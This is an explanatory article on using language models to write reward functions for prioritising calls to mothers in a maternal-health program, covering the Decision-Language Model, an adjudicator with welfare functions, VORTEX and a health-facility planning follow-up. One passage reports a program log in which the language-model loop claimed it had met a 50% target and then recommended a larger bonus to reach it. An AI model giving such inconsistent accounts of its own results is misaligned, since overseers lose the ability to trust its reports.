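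This is a restless bandit problem, in which each option has a state that can change even when the agent doesn't pick it. Each mother is modeled as a Markov decision process with two states. She is engaged if she listens to more than 30 seconds of the week's message, and not engaged otherwise. She may start or stop listening without a call, but a call changes the probability that she does.

Finding the best plan for thousands of mothers takes too much computation, so planners often rank them by a number called the Whittle index. Health workers then call the mothers with the highest indices. A mother's index is the amount the program would have to be paid for not calling her to make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. Suppose the reward for an engaged mother is 1, only next week counts, and a call would raise her chance of listening from 20% to 70%. Her index is then 0.5. Tripling the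 reward for one group's engagement triples its members' indices, which can move the whole group up the list.

The usual reward is 1 for each engaged mother, whoever she is. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which restless bandit policies with fixed goals reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in real use. The language-based methods for changing the goals have run only in simulation.

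### From a sentence to a line of code

The Decision-Language Model needs only a written request from a person. It then works as follows:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request and a list of recorded details about the mothers, such as age, income bracket and who owns the phone. It writes one-line reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate reward in a simulator.
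3. The simulator reports what share of all engagement came from each age, income and education group.
4. The language model compares these reports with the request and picks the best candidate, which serves as an example when it writes new ones.

For a request to focus slightly on the oldest mothers, one result was

reward = s + 0.2 × s × (1 if the mother is in the oldest group, 0 otherwise)

where s is 1 if she is engaged and 0 if not. An engaged mother in the oldest group therefore counts for 1.2 and any other engaged mother for 1.

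Behari and colleagues built the simulator from the records of 7,668 mothers over seven weeks, and each test used a sample of 48 mothers. They tried 16 requests and wrote a target reward for each. A score of 0 means a policy does no better on the target reward than random calls, and 1 means it does as well as a policy trained on the target reward itself.

| Mothers to favour slightly | Usual reward | First attempt | After revision |
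|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Least educated | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Without their own phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| With technical difficulties | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 16 requests | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

These scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of each request, and some of those readings are questionable. All 16 requests are for a slight preference "while still prioritizing all". But the researchers' targets give 0.1 for any engaged mother and another 2 if she belongs to the favoured group, so her engagement counts 21 times as much as that of a mother outside the group. The model's ratio of 1.2 is arguably closer to what "slightly" means. Another request concerns mothers who work early in the morning and late at night, but its target favours those who prefer calls from 8:30 to 10:30 a.m. or from 12:30 to 3:30 p.m.

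A high score also doesn't prove that the model identified the right mothers. For the request about mothers without their own phone, only 11% of the details in the revised rewards matched the target, yet the policies scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that with difficult requests, the model may find other details that correlate with the right ones.

For the request about technical difficulties, the model had to infer which mothers might be hard to reach by phone. The intended group was mothers whose phone belonged to their husband or family. In one example, the model's first reward favoured mothers who couldn't read, used their husband's phone or preferred evening calls. The revision favoured those who used their husband's phone and were affiliated with certain organisations. The simulator's reports couldn't show which version better matched the group the health worker had in mind,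 because they only show who benefits from a reward. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to check the reports and correct the program.

Further training doesn't remove this ambiguity. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller language model on 9,500 pairs of reward functions for 190 requests. Another language model, not a health worker, chose the better reward in each pair. They compared standard training with a more cautious method designed for cases where those choices are unreliable. When asked to favour young and elderly mothers, both versions also rewarded low education, and the standard one rewarded low income too. With clean training data, the cautious version won 35% of comparisons with the rewards in the data, and the standard one won 55%. With deliberately corrupted data, the cautious version won 64% and the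 standard one 45%. Such a large improvement from corrupted data is odd, so these percentages may be unreliable.

Other errors are plain mistakes. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a request to focus on young mothers produced a reward for mothers who had completed sixth to ninth grade, because the code referred to item 7 on the list, an education level. A health worker who doesn't read code probably wouldn't notice the error, but a report of who benefits might reveal it.

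### Choosing between two favoured groups

A request to favour low-income mothers and older mothers has two goals, and the same call can't always serve both. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes picked a reward that helped one group and harmed the other, even when another candidate reward was better for both.

The Social Choice Language Model separates writing rewards from choosing one. A language model writes 20 candidates. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on each part of the request and combines the scores with a welfare function that the user selects: the sum, the product (Nash welfare) or the lowest score (max-min). The user can see which rule determined the choice and change it.

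The scores come from simulations or from a language model that rates each candidate from 1 to 5. Verma and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores can cause only a limited loss of welfare. If each score is within a factor of 0.9 of the truth, the chosen candidate's welfare is at most 19% below the best. The proof assumes all scores are positive, but the simulator's scores are percentage changes, which can be negative.

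The researchers tested 12 two-part requests in a simulation of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. ARMMAN's records showed how mothers behave without calls. Live calls were too rare to give reliable estimates of their effect, so the researchers generated those effects artificially. The table shows how engagement in the two favoured groups changed compared with the usual reward. The adjudicator used simulated scores.

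| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Adjudicator, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Adjudicator, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Adjudicator, lowest score | +11.5% | +2.1% |

When a user asked the Decision-Language Model to favour two groups, one of them typically ended up worse off. The adjudicator prevented this on average. But choosing by the lowest score helped the worse-served group no more than choosing by the sum, and it almost halved the total gain. When a language model supplied the scores, the worse-served group lost engagement under all three rules.

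The results also depend on what "low" and "high" mean. The table counts only the most extreme bracket, such as the lowest incomes. When "low income" covers the bottom three brackets and the other terms are equally broad, the sum of the changes is negative for every method: −8.7% for the Decision-Language Model, −3.4% for the adjudicator using the sum and −0.4% for the adjudicator using the lowest score. A reward can therefore meet a narrow version of a request to help poor mothers partly by taking calls away from mothers who are only slightly less poor.

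### Effects on people the request doesn't mention

In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a health worker asked the Decision-Language Model to favour low-income mothers, and it produced a reward that also reduced engagement among highly educated mothers. The health worker hadn't asked for this and might not have wanted it.

The adjudicator can count such side effects as another goal. It measures them by the earth mover's distance, which is based on how much of a distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into another. If engagement moves from one education level to the next, the distance is small. If the same amount moves from the highest level to the lowest, the distance is larger. Verma and colleagues tested this with the 12 two-part requests and six that named a single group:

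| Method | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator, with shifts scored | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Having an adjudicator score these shifts and select rewards accordingly cut them by about two thirds, without loss to the favoured groups. Some improvement was likely, because the adjudicator selected rewards using the same distance measure that the researchers used to evaluate the results.

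A small shift can still be unfair, because the distance is measured from the usual policy, which may already neglect someone. The distance also covers only recorded details. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, so the simulator can't show whether a request moves calls from one caste to another.

Favouring a group can also reduce total engagement, because the calls may go to mothers who respond less. In the same simulations, total engagement fell by 6.2% under the Decision-Language Model and by 5.4% under the ordinary adjudicator. When the adjudicator also scored total engagement, the loss was 3.9%.

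### Adding a bonus to the existing reward

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the organisation's original reward and let the language model add only a bonus or penalty for calling certain mothers:

reward for calling a mother = original reward + bonus for her characteristics

After each round, the program compares the new policy with the previous one and adds a comment to the next prompt, such as "reward decreased slightly (-1.7), but coverage improved (+5.5%)". Users therefore don't have to choose a trade-off weight, although the size of the bonus acts much like one.

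Xiong and Tambe prove that the process settles on a policy that can't improve on either goal without doing worse on the other. Many policies meet this standard, including some that give one goal almost no weight. The proof also assumes that the language model's feedback points in the right direction on average, which is one of the main things a user would want to test.

The simulation has 800 mothers, half of them with low incomes, and 400 calls a week. Under the original reward, high-income mothers received 78% of the calls. This imbalance follows from the simulation's settings. Calling a mother every week instead of never would raise the long-run share of weeks in which she is engaged by an average of 73 percentage points for the high-income types and 59 for the low-income types. The settings are round numbers and appear to be invented, so the imbalance isn't evidence about real mothers.

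When the request favoured low-income mothers, their share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, although the sample request asked for only a slight preference and the printed prompt set a target of 50%. The program met the request but largely reversed the inequality instead of removing it. Before the change, the average high-income mother received about 3.5 times as many calls as the average low-income mother. Afterwards, the average low-income mother received three times as many as the average high-income mother.

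A printed log for another request, to favour older mothers, shows one way a program can overshoot. After the first round, their share of the calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, while the original reward fell by less than 1%. The program reported that it had met the 50% target, then recommended a larger bonus for older mothers to reach 50%.

In the simulations, VORTEX steadily raised the favoured group's share while keeping most of the original reward. The Decision-Language Model's results fluctuated, and its score on the original reward dropped sharply in one round. This supports keeping the original goal in the reward, but it doesn't show how large a preference should be.

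### Whose priorities count

These methods can serve almost any priority. Verma and colleagues include requests to favour mothers with high incomes, as do Xiong and Tambe. A program that carried out such a request perfectly would get the top score in their tests, even though it moved help away from poorer mothers. Verma and colleagues' welfare functions don't prevent this, because they balance only the groups named in the request.

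The requests also came from researchers. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to make theirs resemble health experts' real goals, but in their tests they didn't ask health workers to write requests or mothers to rate the results.

A 2026 successor removes the reward code but has the same gap. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with the country's health ministry and public health institute on deciding which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model reads advice and decides how many upgrades each district gets. A standard algorithm then picks the sites that bring the most people within two hours' walk of a facility. The plan is sure to cover at least this fraction of the people that the best possible plan would cover:

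1 − e^(−αβ)

α is the share of sites for which the algorithm can overrule the advice, and β sets how close each of those choices must come to the best available site. With both at 1, the guarantee is 63%. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces it to 39%, and lowering α to 0 reduces it to zero. One of the main experiments set α to 0, so its finding that every plan met the guarantee is uninformative, because any plan would have met it.

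In simulations of three regions, coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. A language model wrote all 20 pieces of advice, for four imaginary experts, and also wrote the formula that scored how well the plans followed the advice. Trabelsi and colleagues defend the lower coverage by arguing that experts know things the coverage figures leave out, such as which districts have the worst health. That would be a good reason to accept it if the advice had come from experts.

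A more informative test of the ARMMAN calls would start with requests from health workers who know the mothers. It would compare the resulting reward with one an engineer wrote to guarantee every income group a minimum share of calls. Mothers from favoured and unfavoured groups could then judge the two policies without knowing which came from the health workers' requests.
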